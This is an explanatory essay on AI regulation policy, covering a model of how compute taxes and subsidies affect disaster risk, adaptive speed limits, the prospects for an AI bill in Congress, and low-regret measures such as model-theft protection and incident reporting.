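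Whether a higher price helps depends on the size of that effect, θ. If developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β, where α measures how strongly safety responds to extra compute and β how strongly performance does. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the critical value of θ is 1, and a tax makes every developer halve the compute it uses for safety and for performance. If θ is 1.5, each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19%. If θ is 0.5, they fall by about 16%, because doing less safety work raises the risk more than having a less capable system lowers it.

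Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so a general tax on compute could be harmful. A cap on capability research is safer in this respect, since developers can still use as much compute as they like for safety.

Jensen and colleagues also ask what happens if a government makes compute cheaper for one developer. With a large enough subsidy, that developer gets so far ahead that it can be very safe, and the chance of a disaster falls towards zero. A small subsidy often does harm by making the race closer or giving the developer a reason to compete harder. It can do so even if the developer is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals, which they define as thinking safety is harder to achieve. A government that wanted to help a careful company keep a large margin would have to favour it heavily, which is what people who worry about regulatory capture fear.

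Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study rules for a technology whose dangers society is still discovering. In Gan's summary, they show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, which is the result a rule secures even when evidence about the dangers arrives in the least helpful way. Amodei's waiting period is somewhat adaptive, because an agency could lengthen it if new models proved more dangerous than expected. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's result is about learning how dangerous a technology is, whereas Gan's regulator doesn't know how much protection safety research will provide.

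### What Congress could pass in time

Any of these rules would need political support. After November's elections, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks they might have to weaken the bill until it was not very useful.

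ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the United States has room for some delay, which helps answer the likely objection that a US law would only help China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American companies would have less worth stealing. A margin of months is therefore easier to defend than one of several years.

Passing a law may not be enough if an agency then has to fill in the details. In an objection on the AI Futures Project's blog, an unnamed reader estimates that drafting a rule, collecting public comments and publishing the final version takes 12 to 24 months, after which a single judge could suspend it. An 18-month takeoff might be over by then. Congress can write a waiting period of 60 or 90 days into the statute itself, but Amodei's capability levels would have to wait for the agency. If time is short, the best proxy may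 therefore be a crude number that Congress can agree on quickly.

Congress could also begin with measures that are useful whichever margin it chooses. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend "low-regret" preparations that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Wiblin thinks that protecting models from theft could win large majorities in both parties, and sees signs that requiring companies to report incidents could too. Neither measure would slow anyone down much. Audited reports of how companies use their compute would be another low-regret step, because officials will need them to enforce either a waiting period or a cap. These reports would take time to set up, so a government that chose a margin first might be unable to enforce it right away.
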